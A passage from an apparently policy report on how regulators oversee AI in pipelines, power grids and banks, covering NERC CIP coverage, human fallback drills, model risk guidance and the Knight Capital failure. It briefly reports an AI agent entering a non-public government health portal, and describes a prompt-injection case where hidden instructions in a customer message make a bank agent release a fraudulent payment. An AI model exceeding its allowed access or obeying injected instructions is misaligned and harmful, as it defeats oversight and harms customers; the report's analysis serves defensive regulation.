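Dempsey argues that the revision does not fit this description. He compares it with the federal rule on child-resistant medicine caps. At least 85 percent of the children in a group of 200 young children must fail to open the cap within five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail within ten. Manufacturers can design the cap however they like, and anyone can repeat the test. No regulator has been willing to set a similar figure for the share of hackers that a pipeline must keep out, and there is no agreed way to measure that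 share.

Dempsey calls most of the revision management-based, meaning it requires companies to have certain plans and procedures. As with the NIST framework, an inspector can confirm that a plan exists but can't tell how well it works. Calling such a rule performance-based may lead the public to think the government is holding companies to a result.

Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, agrees that critics of the July 2021 directive really wanted management-based rules or broad principles. But he considers its patching deadlines among the most performance-based cyber rules ever written, because they were specific and measurable. Dempsey's label seems more useful, because installing a patch within 30 days is a step toward security, and a company could meet every deadline and still suffer a serious break-in.

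Rules that require measurable results also have problems. Volkswagen designed a device to defeat emissions tests, so its cars met the standard only during testing. A strict target can also pull staff away from more serious risks. Healey notes that attackers exploit only a small fraction of software flaws, so a company rushing to patch them all may neglect a greater threat.

Healey identifies recovery time as one of the few cybersecurity results that a regulator can easily measure. In 2003, financial regulators set a goal for certain vital firms to resume work within two hours of a disruption. A similar limit could apply to one AI oversight requirement, the duty to keep human control with a fallback. The three examples below use invented figures to show how that duty could be written for a water plant that uses AI to control its pumps and chemicals.

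| Type of rule | What the utility must do | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Install a switch that disconnects the AI, and have two people trained in manual operation on every shift | The switch, training records and staff schedules |
| Management-based | Write a plan for manual operation and review it every year | The plan and the date of its last review |
| Performance-based | Take manual control within 30 minutes of an order to disconnect the AI, then keep water pressure and chlorine within safe limits for 12 hours | An unannounced drill |

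The performance-based version works because the inspector can time the change and read the gauges. It also lets plants comply in different ways. One utility might keep an extra operator on duty, while another might install a simple automatic controller without AI, if the rule accepts that as a fallback.

A few successful drills would not prove that the fallback is reliable. A utility that would fail one attempt in four still has about a 32 percent chance of passing four yearly drills in a row. More frequent drills would give better evidence, but each one takes staff time and could disrupt the supply if it goes wrong. The inspector would also need to hold drills at different times of day, because a plant that does well on a weekday morning may have nobody on site at night.

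The 30-minute limit also starts too late to catch some failures. If the AI gradually lowers the chlorine dose too far, staff might not notice for days, and the utility could then meet the limit after customers had already drunk the water. The rule would need a second part, such as an alarm on a separate sensor that the AI does not control. A regulator could test that too, by feeding the system a false reading and timing the response.

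The prescriptive version might still be best for many small utilities. Healey suggests specific rules for water because the sector changes slowly and its utilities resemble one another, and people who work with the CIP standards said that small electric utilities wanted exact instructions. The types can also be combined. Dempsey describes pipeline safety rules that require a particular protection against corrosion, give a formula for the highest safe pressure, and let each company design its own program for preventing damage from digging. A water rule could likewise require the switch and the training, then use a drill to test whether they work.

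### Why the pipeline rules lasted

TSA had a stronger legal position than EPA because its statute let it give orders directly to pipeline companies in an emergency. EPA had to derive a cybersecurity duty from regulations about inspecting water systems, and needed the states to carry it out. This gave unwilling states a reason to sue and a plausible case.

This difference probably also affected the negotiations. Pipeline operators disliked the 2021 directive, but it bound them until TSA changed it, so they had good reason to help write a version they could follow. Once the court suspended EPA's memorandum, opponents could get what they wanted by waiting.

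The Colonial shutdown also helped TSA because millions of people saw the effects of a cyberattack on a pipeline, which made it hard to argue that voluntary guidelines were enough. Water had no comparable disaster before 2023. In 2021, a hacker reportedly tried to add dangerous amounts of lye to the water in Oldsmar, Florida, but this was only an attempt, and it involved one town. The 2026 attacks reached many more places, but Congress had not acted in response by early December, perhaps because the harm was limited and brief. Visible failures do not reliably lead to rules, even when attackers exploit weaknesses that regulators have already identified.

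Operators' resources may matter most after a rule takes effect. TSA's proposed rule would cover 115 pipeline operators, few enough for an agency to review each plan and discuss it with the company. EPA's memorandum applied to water systems of every size, including many with a handful of staff. Even if EPA had won in court, states would have had to find qualified inspectors, and towns would have had to pay for repairs. The high rate of violations under the 2018 water law suggests that clear legal power would not have been enough.

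The pipeline directives have lasted more than five years, but it is less clear how much safer they have made pipelines. Dempsey's objection applies here too, because TSA can count approved plans and completed tests but has no agreed measure of the attacks they prevented.

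## AI in grid operations and the rules that already reach it

NERC has not yet written a reliability standard for the AI tools that power companies use in operations, but its CIP standards already cover some of these tools. Coverage depends mainly on how quickly a tool's failure could harm the bulk-power system and which network it runs on, and very little on the quality of its answers.

### Where power companies use AI

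Besides forecasting demand, utilities use AI to forecast the weather and manage trees near power lines, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade news. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for inspections and for finding equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone data.

Grid operators also want AI to advise control-room staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the main Texas grid operator, describes systems that could give staff real-time recommendations when they must respond quickly to a change in demand or generation. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, saw such tools as a possible way to reduce operators' data overload and mental strain. NREL, a federal energy laboratory, has studied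 eGridGPT, a language model for grid operations.

Since long before today's AI, software has adjusted the output of power plants every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance, without a person approving each adjustment. But that software follows a formula that engineers can check. An AI agent could choose among many kinds of action, and engineers might not be able to predict its choice.

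The newest evidence on adoption comes from FERC staff, who audited several companies' compliance with the CIP standards in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, they found AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot "increasingly embedded" in networks subject to the standards. These are general-purpose assistants, so the finding is better evidence that office tools are moving closer to control systems than that AI is running the grid. The audits also covered too few companies to estimate an industry-wide adoption rate.

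### One tool in four versions

Suppose a utility runs its transmission lines from a high-impact control center, the category with the strictest CIP rules. The utility buys an AI tool that works out how to relieve an overloaded line, for instance by lowering output at one power plant and raising it at another.

Under the main test of coverage, which is in NERC's glossary, the standards apply to a programmable device if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. Having backup equipment does not exempt a device. The utility then groups the devices that meet the test into systems and rates each system's impact.

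The table compares four versions of the tool under the CIP standards now in force.

| Version | Access | Change control | Suppliers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on the control system's network | The utility approves users and removes them when they leave | It records software versions and authorizes changes | Rules apply only if the tool itself meets the 15-minute test | It logs security events |
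| Agent that issues commands | Same as for the adviser | Same, plus a security test before each change | It needs a plan for security risks in purchases | Same as for the adviser |
| Model in a supplier's cloud | It controls who sees sensitive grid data and can cut the supplier's connection | Rules reach its own devices but hardly reach the supplier's model | It needs a plan if the purchase is for a covered system | It can watch its own end of the connection |
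| Agent at a local distribution utility | Usually no CIP rule | Usually no CIP rule | Usually no CIP rule | Usually no CIP rule |

The AI tool that advises control-room operators is the hardest to classify. Operators can ignore bad advice, so the utility could argue that the tool's failure would not by itself harm the grid. But operators may act on a recommendation within a minute or two, and NERC's classification guidance includes tools they use to monitor the grid in real time. A next-day forecast would almost certainly not be covered.

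An adviser that fails the 15-minute test must still have most of the same protections if it shares the control system's protected network, because an intruder could use it to reach more important devices. If it were on the office network, most of the rules would not apply to it, but the utility would still have to protect any sensitive information about its control systems that staff gave the adviser.

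An agent that can issue commands easily meets the test, because someone who misused it could overload a line within seconds. But the access rules fit it awkwardly because NERC wrote them largely for people. An engineer needs training and a criminal-history check before getting access, and neither makes sense for software. FERC staff have nonetheless linked AI tools to CIP-004's requirements on granting and revoking access and protecting sensitive information. They found that companies generally had the tools under control but managed the tools' access in different ways.

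Much lighter duties would also apply if the utility had installed the agent at a low-impact site, such as a small battery plant. Folkerth explains in *CIP low impact from the ground up* that, since April 2026, the owner of such a site must be able to identify a supplier's remote connection, cut it off and detect malicious traffic on it. Folkerth, who works for one of the regional bodies that audit for NERC, also suggests keeping change control over the firewall, but as advice rather than a duty.

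Low-impact sites can pose a greater risk when several are controlled together. FERC's auditors found two arrangements in which a parent company or a contractor controlled generation for several companies from one control center. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had rated its own systems as low impact. An AI supplier could easily create the same problem. If its agent ran ten 200-megawatt batteries, each for a different owner, it would control 2,000 megawatts. That is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact control center, even though each owner's battery is far below it.

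The auditors also found solar, wind or battery plants selling power before their owners had registered with NERC or classified their systems. One plant had operated above the size threshold for more than a year. Lee reported that some companies were exploring AI agents at these kinds of sites, so the newest uses of AI may be at plants that have not yet entered the compliance system.

### When the model runs in a supplier's cloud

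The current standards define a covered device by its physical hardware, as NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) notes. A utility has to say where that hardware is and who has physical access to it. This is difficult if a supplier runs the AI model on rented machines and moves it from one to another.

A utility could have a cloud model send recommendations or commands through a gateway in its control center. The CIP standards would cover the gateway, and the utility would need a way to disconnect the supplier, but the standards would mostly not cover the model itself. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, a supplier can replace the model overnight without changing any item in the utility's record of its software. The product name would stay the same, and the utility might not file a change request.

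Revised standards will make cloud services easier to use. FERC approved 11 of them in March 2026, and they take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). They focus more on security objectives and less on the steps for meeting them. NERC expects the new information-protection standard to work when a third party owns the disks that store or process a utility's sensitive data.

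The new change-control standard also lets a utility authorize some changes in advance, which suits software that creates and patches temporary machines automatically. It does little for AI oversight because it concerns changes to security controls, and a new model's recommendations can be worse even when all of those controls remain intact.

### The same agent at a local utility

Section 215 excludes local distribution, so the CIP standards would usually not apply if a local utility used the agent to switch neighborhood lines or direct customers' batteries, no matter how much authority the agent had.

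The standards do cover some distribution equipment that protects the wider grid, including automatic systems under common control that can disconnect at least 300 megawatts of customer demand to prevent a collapse. The standards would apply to an agent built into such a system.

The exclusion follows a legal boundary, but excluded equipment can still affect the transmission grid. An agent that told 100,000 home batteries to start charging at five kilowatts each would add 500 megawatts of demand, as much as a large generating unit produces, and the transmission grid would have to supply it. In 2025, FERC staff touched on a related problem when they advised companies to consider small distributed resources in rating their control centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). That advice helps only if a company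 registered with NERC controls the batteries.

### Secure systems with unreliable models

The agent in the high-impact control center is the best protected of the four versions, but even there the rules only partly meet the seven duties.

| Duty | What existing standards require | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of high- and medium-impact systems, reviewed at least every 15 months | Which systems contain AI, and which data they use |
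| Testing before use | A check that a change will not weaken security controls | A check that the agent makes good decisions |
| Human control with a fallback | Certified operators, and a plan for losing the control center | A drill with only the AI switched off |
| Change control | Approval of changes to installed software | Changes to training data, or to a model that a supplier hosts |
| Incident reporting | Reports of attacks and attempted attacks, and of certain large disturbances whatever their cause | AI errors that staff catch, or that cause smaller disturbances |
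| Supplier assurance | A plan covering security flaws, incidents and the integrity of software | Evidence of accuracy, and notice before a model changes |
| Independent audit | Audits by the regional bodies | A standard for judging the model |

The gap is widest for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data. Suppose the agent's supplier trained it before 2,000 megawatts of solar farms joined the region. Its commands slowly become less suitable, and on a cloudy afternoon it reacts too late to an overloaded line. The utility would still have met the CIP standards throughout if it had approved every user, installed every patch and logged every session.

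NERC's operating standards partly fill this gap. A transmission operator must assess the state of its system at least every 30 minutes. If it exceeds a limit that protects against widespread failure, it must get back within that limit in a set time of at most 30 minutes. These rules are performance-based, so a utility that broke one could not use the AI as an excuse.

Another operating standard comes closer to requiring accuracy checks. It requires a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind the real-time assessments, and for telling operators when that quality is poor. If an AI tool did part of the analysis, the utility would have to think about how to recognize a bad answer. However, the standard does not set a maximum error rate or require testing the tool under unusual conditions before it is used.

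NERC already requires planners to compare their computer models of the grid with its actual behavior at least once every two years. A similar comparison for AI would not be a radical addition, though it might have to happen more often if the supplier updated the model every month.

Staff certification adds a human check, since people who run the transmission system in real time must hold a NERC credential. Their employers must train them and verify that they can perform important tasks. When one of those tasks changes, the employer has six months to verify that staff can do the new version. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent cannot be one. But a utility can automate much of the work, and a certified operator who has watched an agent handle every overload for two years may be slow to handle one alone. The training standards require operators to practice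 for emergencies, but not specifically for the failure of an AI tool.

### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

Most of NERC's work on AI as an operating tool has been advice or discussion. When the Energy Department asked how AI could improve the grid, in connection with a 2023 executive order, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on AI's potential benefits for reliability. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but utilities are not required to follow it.

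FERC staff went a little further in the audit report of October 13, 2026, which linked AI tools to enforceable access requirements and suggested points to consider under the standards on network boundaries, system security, information protection and suppliers. The report did not create a new standard, and its recommendations beyond existing requirements are voluntary, but it gives auditors a reason to ask about an AI assistant that a utility might have regarded as office software.

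Two other projects will affect AI, though neither is specifically about it. In September 2025, FERC gave NERC 18 months to address gaps in the supply-chain rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). In August 2026, FERC approved a broader standard for monitoring traffic inside protected networks, as Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports. Such monitoring might reveal an AI agent contacting a device for the first time, but a harmful command sent to the usual device in the usual format would look normal.

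FERC has been more forceful about AI's use of electricity. In its July 2026 order on data centers, it praised NERC's voluntary work but called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). FERC required standards by December 31, 2026. NERC had already proposed to finish by then, so the order mainly turned its plan into an obligation.

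### What FERC could order now

FERC could use the same power to order NERC to write a standard for any AI that can command bulk-power equipment or that operators depend on in real time. The standard could require utilities to record each model version, test it on past emergencies before use, and hold a yearly drill with the AI switched off.

The statute gives this idea a reasonable legal basis. Its definition of the bulk-power system, which First and Faugust quote, includes the "control systems necessary for operating" the transmission network. The statute also defines reliable operation as preventing cascading failures after a cybersecurity incident or an "unanticipated failure of system elements". A standard could therefore address an AI system's own mistakes, which the CIP standards' definition of a cyber incident does not cover.

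To use this power, FERC would need to show a connection to the reliability of the bulk-power system, so it could not regulate a utility's billing chatbot. It also could not regulate an AI company merely for selling a model, because section 215 covers users, owners and operators of the system. A company whose agent ran power plants might count as an operator, and FERC's finding about contractors suggests that this question will come up.

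### State commissions and local distribution

State utility commissions have the clearest authority over AI on local lines. Section 215 preserves states' power to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of their electric service, as long as they do not contradict a federal standard. It also lets New York alone set rules for greater reliability than the federal standards provide, as long as those rules do not reduce reliability elsewhere.

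New York has gone furthest in asking utilities about AI. On September 17, 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by November 16. The utilities had to describe each system, its purpose and "the level of human oversight", according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. They also had to disclose how they tested systems before use, how staff could override them and how they protected private data. The commission plans to compare these practices with common AI governance frameworks.

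The legal basis is the utilities' existing duty to provide safe and reliable service, so the commission did not wait for a new AI law. Besides cyberattacks, Utility Dive reports, the commission cited hallucinations, bias and "functional brittleness" as risks that could affect the safety of critical infrastructure.

The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human objectives. This broad definition prevents utilities from excluding tools they consider unimportant, as many did under the early CIP standards. But it also includes routine forecasting software, so the commission will have to identify the few systems that could cause an outage.

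An inventory also goes out of date. A utility would usually know less about a supplier's agent than the supplier does, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its own agents had entered a non-public part of an Australian government health portal in June. A commission employee called the order "step zero" and planned to propose updates as new uses appeared. The commission's chair said that utilities would report twice a year, but the written order requires only the two initial filings.

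Arizona is at an earlier stage. One of its utility commissioners opened an inquiry in March 2026 into AI in utilities' planning, storm response, plant operations and distribution systems. The commission scheduled a workshop for October 21 with four utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group.

A commission could go on to require tests and manual fallbacks for distribution systems, and could make compliance a condition of cost recovery. But many states give their commissions little or no authority over city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which often have the fewest people to evaluate an AI tool. Suppliers might also face 50 different sets of rules unless commissions agreed on a common form for inventories and tests.

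### The case for waiting

Power companies have a serious argument that binding AI rules would be premature. PJM, which runs the transmission grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., has tried AI in several parts of its work. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has enormous potential but that companies will not realize it overnight, and identifies five needs they must meet first. A standard based on the tools of 2026 might not suit those of 2030, much as the CIP password rules now discourage some passphrases.

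Compliance could also discourage useful tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI adviser would save a utility $300,000 a year by helping staff use its lines more efficiently, but compliance would cost $400,000. The utility would go without the adviser, leaving its operators with less help on a difficult day. NERC says that the CIP standards should not hinder companies from using new technology securely.

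This is a good argument against applying the same detailed rule to every AI tool, but a weaker one against rules that get stricter as a tool's authority increases. A tool that only gives advice might need just an inventory entry and a record of its updates, while an agent that can switch off a transmission line needs realistic tests and a fallback that operators have practiced. If nobody can write such tests yet because the technology is too immature, it probably shouldn't control the line.

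Waiting also carries risks. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before dependence on AI becomes too hard to reverse. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle to manage. The comparison seems apt for the grid, where equipment can stay in service for decades and a utility may have to interrupt operations to replace it.

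Their point is stronger because standards take years to develop and approve. If FERC ordered an AI standard in January 2027 and gave NERC 18 months, as it did for supply chains, NERC would submit one in July 2028. The 11 revised CIP standards needed about 20 months for approval and will take effect about two years after that. At the same pace, an AI standard would bind utilities from about the spring of 2032. FERC could move faster, as it has on data centers, but waiting for the technology to mature would delay the standard further while utilities continued to install the tools.

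## Banks and financial markets: supervising the models firms use

Bank examiners can ask how a bank tests its AI without needing the kind of AI standard that the grid still lacks. They judge whether a bank operates prudently, not only whether it obeys specific rules, and this has long given them influence over banks' models. But in 2026 the federal agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on models, and two of the agencies limited when examiners can demand changes.

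### How examiners influence banks

NERC's auditors compare a utility's records with written requirements. Bank examiners do this too, but they can also object to imprudent practices that no rule forbids. Federal law requires them to examine most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners assigned all year. Examiners can read internal reports, interview staff and ask how a model performed in testing, even if no rule required the test.

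Three federal agencies do most of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the state-chartered banks between them, and the Federal Reserve also supervises the companies that own banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. They usually do so alongside a federal agency.

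An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that goes to the bank's board. Banks generally may not publish these findings, so their customers rarely learn of them. Examiners also give each bank a confidential rating. For the largest banking companies, a Federal Reserve rating determines whether they are "well managed" (MLex, *US senator urges Fed to withdraw proposal*, 2025). A company that loses this status can lose its freedom to buy other companies or enter new lines of business.

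If a problem continues, the agencies can formally order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", fine it in some cases, or end its deposit insurance, as the OCC and FDIC explained in the Federal Register (2026). Some orders limit a bank's business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after its staff opened accounts without customers' permission. The limit lasted until June 2025, and it probably worried other banks more than a fine would have.

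These powers give banks a reason to follow guidance that is not binding. Suppose guidance recommends testing a model before use, and a bank skips the test. The bank has not broken a rule, but an examiner might treat the missing test as a sign of poor management, issue a finding and lower the bank's rating. A bank that hopes to buy a competitor would probably run the test to protect its rating. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that criticizes examiners' discretion, argues that such informal findings "often operate as de facto mandates".

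### Model risk management

The best example of this influence is model risk management, the practice of testing, independently challenging and governing the models a bank relies on. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out their expectations in guidance known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The revision keeps the main parts of the 2011 approach but gives banks more freedom in applying them.

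The revision defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. This covers a program that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, but not a spreadsheet that adds up the day's payments or a fixed instruction to hold every transfer above $10,000. The 2011 definition was somewhat broader because it did not require a method to be complex.

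Validation means checking whether a model works as expected and where it is unreliable. Banks generally do this before first using a model. They examine its design and data, compare its estimates with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends telling users about the model's limitations and considering temporary limits on its use.

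Monitoring can catch drift, which the CIP standards largely miss. Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly blocks two in every 1,000 honest payments at launch, and the bank has set a limit of three. A year later, customers have changed how they shop and the model wrongly blocks five. The bank would see that the model had passed its limit and consider adjusting or replacing it, even though nobody had attacked the model or changed its code.

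The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. An expert who reports to the model's developer may hesitate to criticize it, and even an independent reviewer can't stop a bad launch if managers ignore the review.

Governance covers who is responsible for each model, what the bank documents, and how it keeps its inventory of models. Internal auditors check whether this process works but don't repeat the validation. Banks also consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions. When a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn how the model works and monitor its accuracy.

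Unlike most security rules, model risk management covers the quality of a model's answers. It also covers several of the seven duties in some form, but it depends on examiners being willing to press banks that do it badly.

### What changed in April 2026

The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the revision, the timing depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical considerations. A bank can do less for models it considers immaterial, in some cases just listing them and watching for changes. The agencies expect the revised guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

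The agencies also limited how examiners can use the guidance. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that departing from the new guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Rules from 2021 had already restricted such criticism. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but they must prove more than a missing validation report.

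The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning, such as conventional fraud models. A bank should use its general risk management to decide what controls it needs for the excluded tools.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Five federal agencies had made a similar request in March 2021 about financial firms' use of AI, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

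The exclusion is defensible because validation works best on a model that produces a number, which the bank can later compare with the real result. An agent may write a letter, search several databases and choose among dozens of actions, and more than one way of handling the same case may be acceptable. Guidance written too early could make banks spend time on unsuitable tests.

But the exclusion leaves banks with the least specific guidance on the tools that may have the most freedom to act. It could also encourage banks to replace conventional models with generative ones, because that would move the work outside the guidance, although a careful bank would apply similar controls anyway.

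### One bank agent

Suppose a large bank uses two AI tools to deal with suspicious payments. A conventional fraud model scores each payment. An agent built on a supplier's language model then reads the score, the account history and the customer's recent messages. The agent can release the payment, block it or freeze the account.

| Duty | Fraud model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The guidance describes an inventory of models as common practice | The bank decides whether and how to list it |
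| Testing before use | Validation, generally before first use | The bank chooses the tests |
| Human control with a fallback | Possible limits on use, but no drill without the model | The bank decides which actions need a person's approval |
| Change control | More validation depending on how much and how often the model changes | The bank decides how to handle a supplier's new version |
| Incident reporting | A separate binding rule covers serious incidents | The same rule applies |
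| Supplier assurance | The bank should understand and monitor a supplier's model | General guidance on suppliers applies |
| Independent audit | Internal audit reviews the process, and examiners can look at it | Examiners can look at it but have no guidance specific to agents |

Incident reporting is the only row with a specific binding duty. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule can also cover incidents that aren't attacks, such as a failed software upgrade that locks out many customers. The bank might have to report it if the agent wrongly froze thousands of accounts at once, but probably not if it wrongly froze ten a day for a year.

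The bank could adapt the methods of model risk management to the agent. It might run the agent on 10,000 past cases and have fraud investigators judge the results. Validating the fraud model and the language model separately would not be enough, because a thief could send the bank a message containing hidden instructions to treat a payment as verified. The fraud model might correctly give the payment a high fraud score, and the agent might release it anyway.

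*Frontier and agentic AI*, by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and its research partners, suggests that it is better to examine the whole system in use, including what it can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect. An examiner using this approach would ask how accurate the agent is and why it can freeze accounts at all.

Examiners may not need new rules to ask such questions. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that banks' AI operates safely. Harker is probably right that they can ask, but it is less clear what they can require if the answers are poor.

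### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Securities regulation requires firms to control their automated systems, and Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is a good test of that requirement. Knight was a brokerage firm that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US stocks. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong.

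Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped this function from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but did not retest the old function.

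In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

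During the failure, which lasted about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million. Its trades also helped move share prices for other investors, including 37 stocks that moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff then noticed a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but reaching that limit did not stop the router. While trading continued, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the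 old function on those servers too.

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

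Knight had no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it, no firm-wide capital limit that automatically stopped trading, and no written procedure for installing the router's code or disconnecting a faulty system. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's loss, so the loss was a much stronger warning to other brokers.

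Operators can neglect safeguards even when they bear the harm themselves. Knight took a large loss that a second technician could have prevented by checking eight servers. A binding duty can therefore help when a company misjudges its own risk, as well as when others would bear the harm.

But the duty did not prevent the failure. Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and decided that it complied. In that review, it mainly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, and did not consider how the router might malfunction. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a trading system, but it fixed only that problem. Its chief executive later certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the rule required certification that the controls themselves complied.

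The rule applies no matter what kind of software places an order. If an AI agent traded on a broker's behalf, the broker would need the same controls, even though the SEC wrote the rule before such agents existed. The controls limit what the agent can do when it makes a mistake, but they do not check whether its investments are wise.

A bank regulator could require a similar limit on the payments agent. Separate software that the agent could not change might block it from freezing more than 100 accounts an hour without a person's approval. An examiner could test the limit by simulating 101 freeze requests within an hour, and would not need to understand how the language model works. The limit would not catch a slow series of smaller mistakes, so the bank would still need to monitor the agent's decisions.

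### Reaching the companies that supply the AI

Banks get much of their AI from other companies, and one supplier's failure can affect many banks at once. Buying from several suppliers may not solve this. The DFSA paper warns that the suppliers may all depend on the same underlying infrastructure or models.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US bank regulators directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks, such as processing payments or keeping accounts, much as if the bank did the work itself. The law probably covers a company that runs a fraud-detection system for banks, but it is less certain whether it covers a developer that sells the same general-purpose language model to banks, hospitals and retailers.

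The gap is larger for credit unions because their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, has lacked the power to examine suppliers since a temporary authority expired at the end of 2001. It can only ask suppliers to cooperate. If a bank and a credit union bought the same payments agent, a bank regulator might be able to inspect the supplier, while the credit union regulator would have to rely on the credit union's records.

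The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has urged Congress to close this gap since 2015, and repeated the recommendation in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services. GAO found that regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. It also found the credit union regulator's guidance on model risk too limited in scope and detail, and recommended that the regulator broaden it.

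The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act lets EU authorities designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models, though several supplied AI along with cloud services.

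Each designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that does not cooperate may have to pay up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue each day for as long as six months. It can refuse a recommendation but must explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or stop their use of the service.

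Supervisors would find that last power hard to use, because if hundreds of banks depend on one cloud company, making them leave quickly could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The power to inspect and publicly embarrass a supplier may be more useful. Problems with suppliers have continued under the law. Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities faced calls in December 2026 to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

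### How supervisors responded to AI in 2026

US officials began the year mainly by offering voluntary guidance. In February the Treasury published an AI glossary and a risk management framework for financial firms, the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

Concern then grew about AI-enabled attacks. After Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in software, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the largest banks together to discuss the danger (Auto Remarketing, *Fed's Bowman outlines 3 steps*). On May 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top official for bank supervision, argued for guidance that could adapt as AI changed (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026). In September, she wanted boards and managers to be active in preventing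 cyber incidents, but favored oversight that varied with a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

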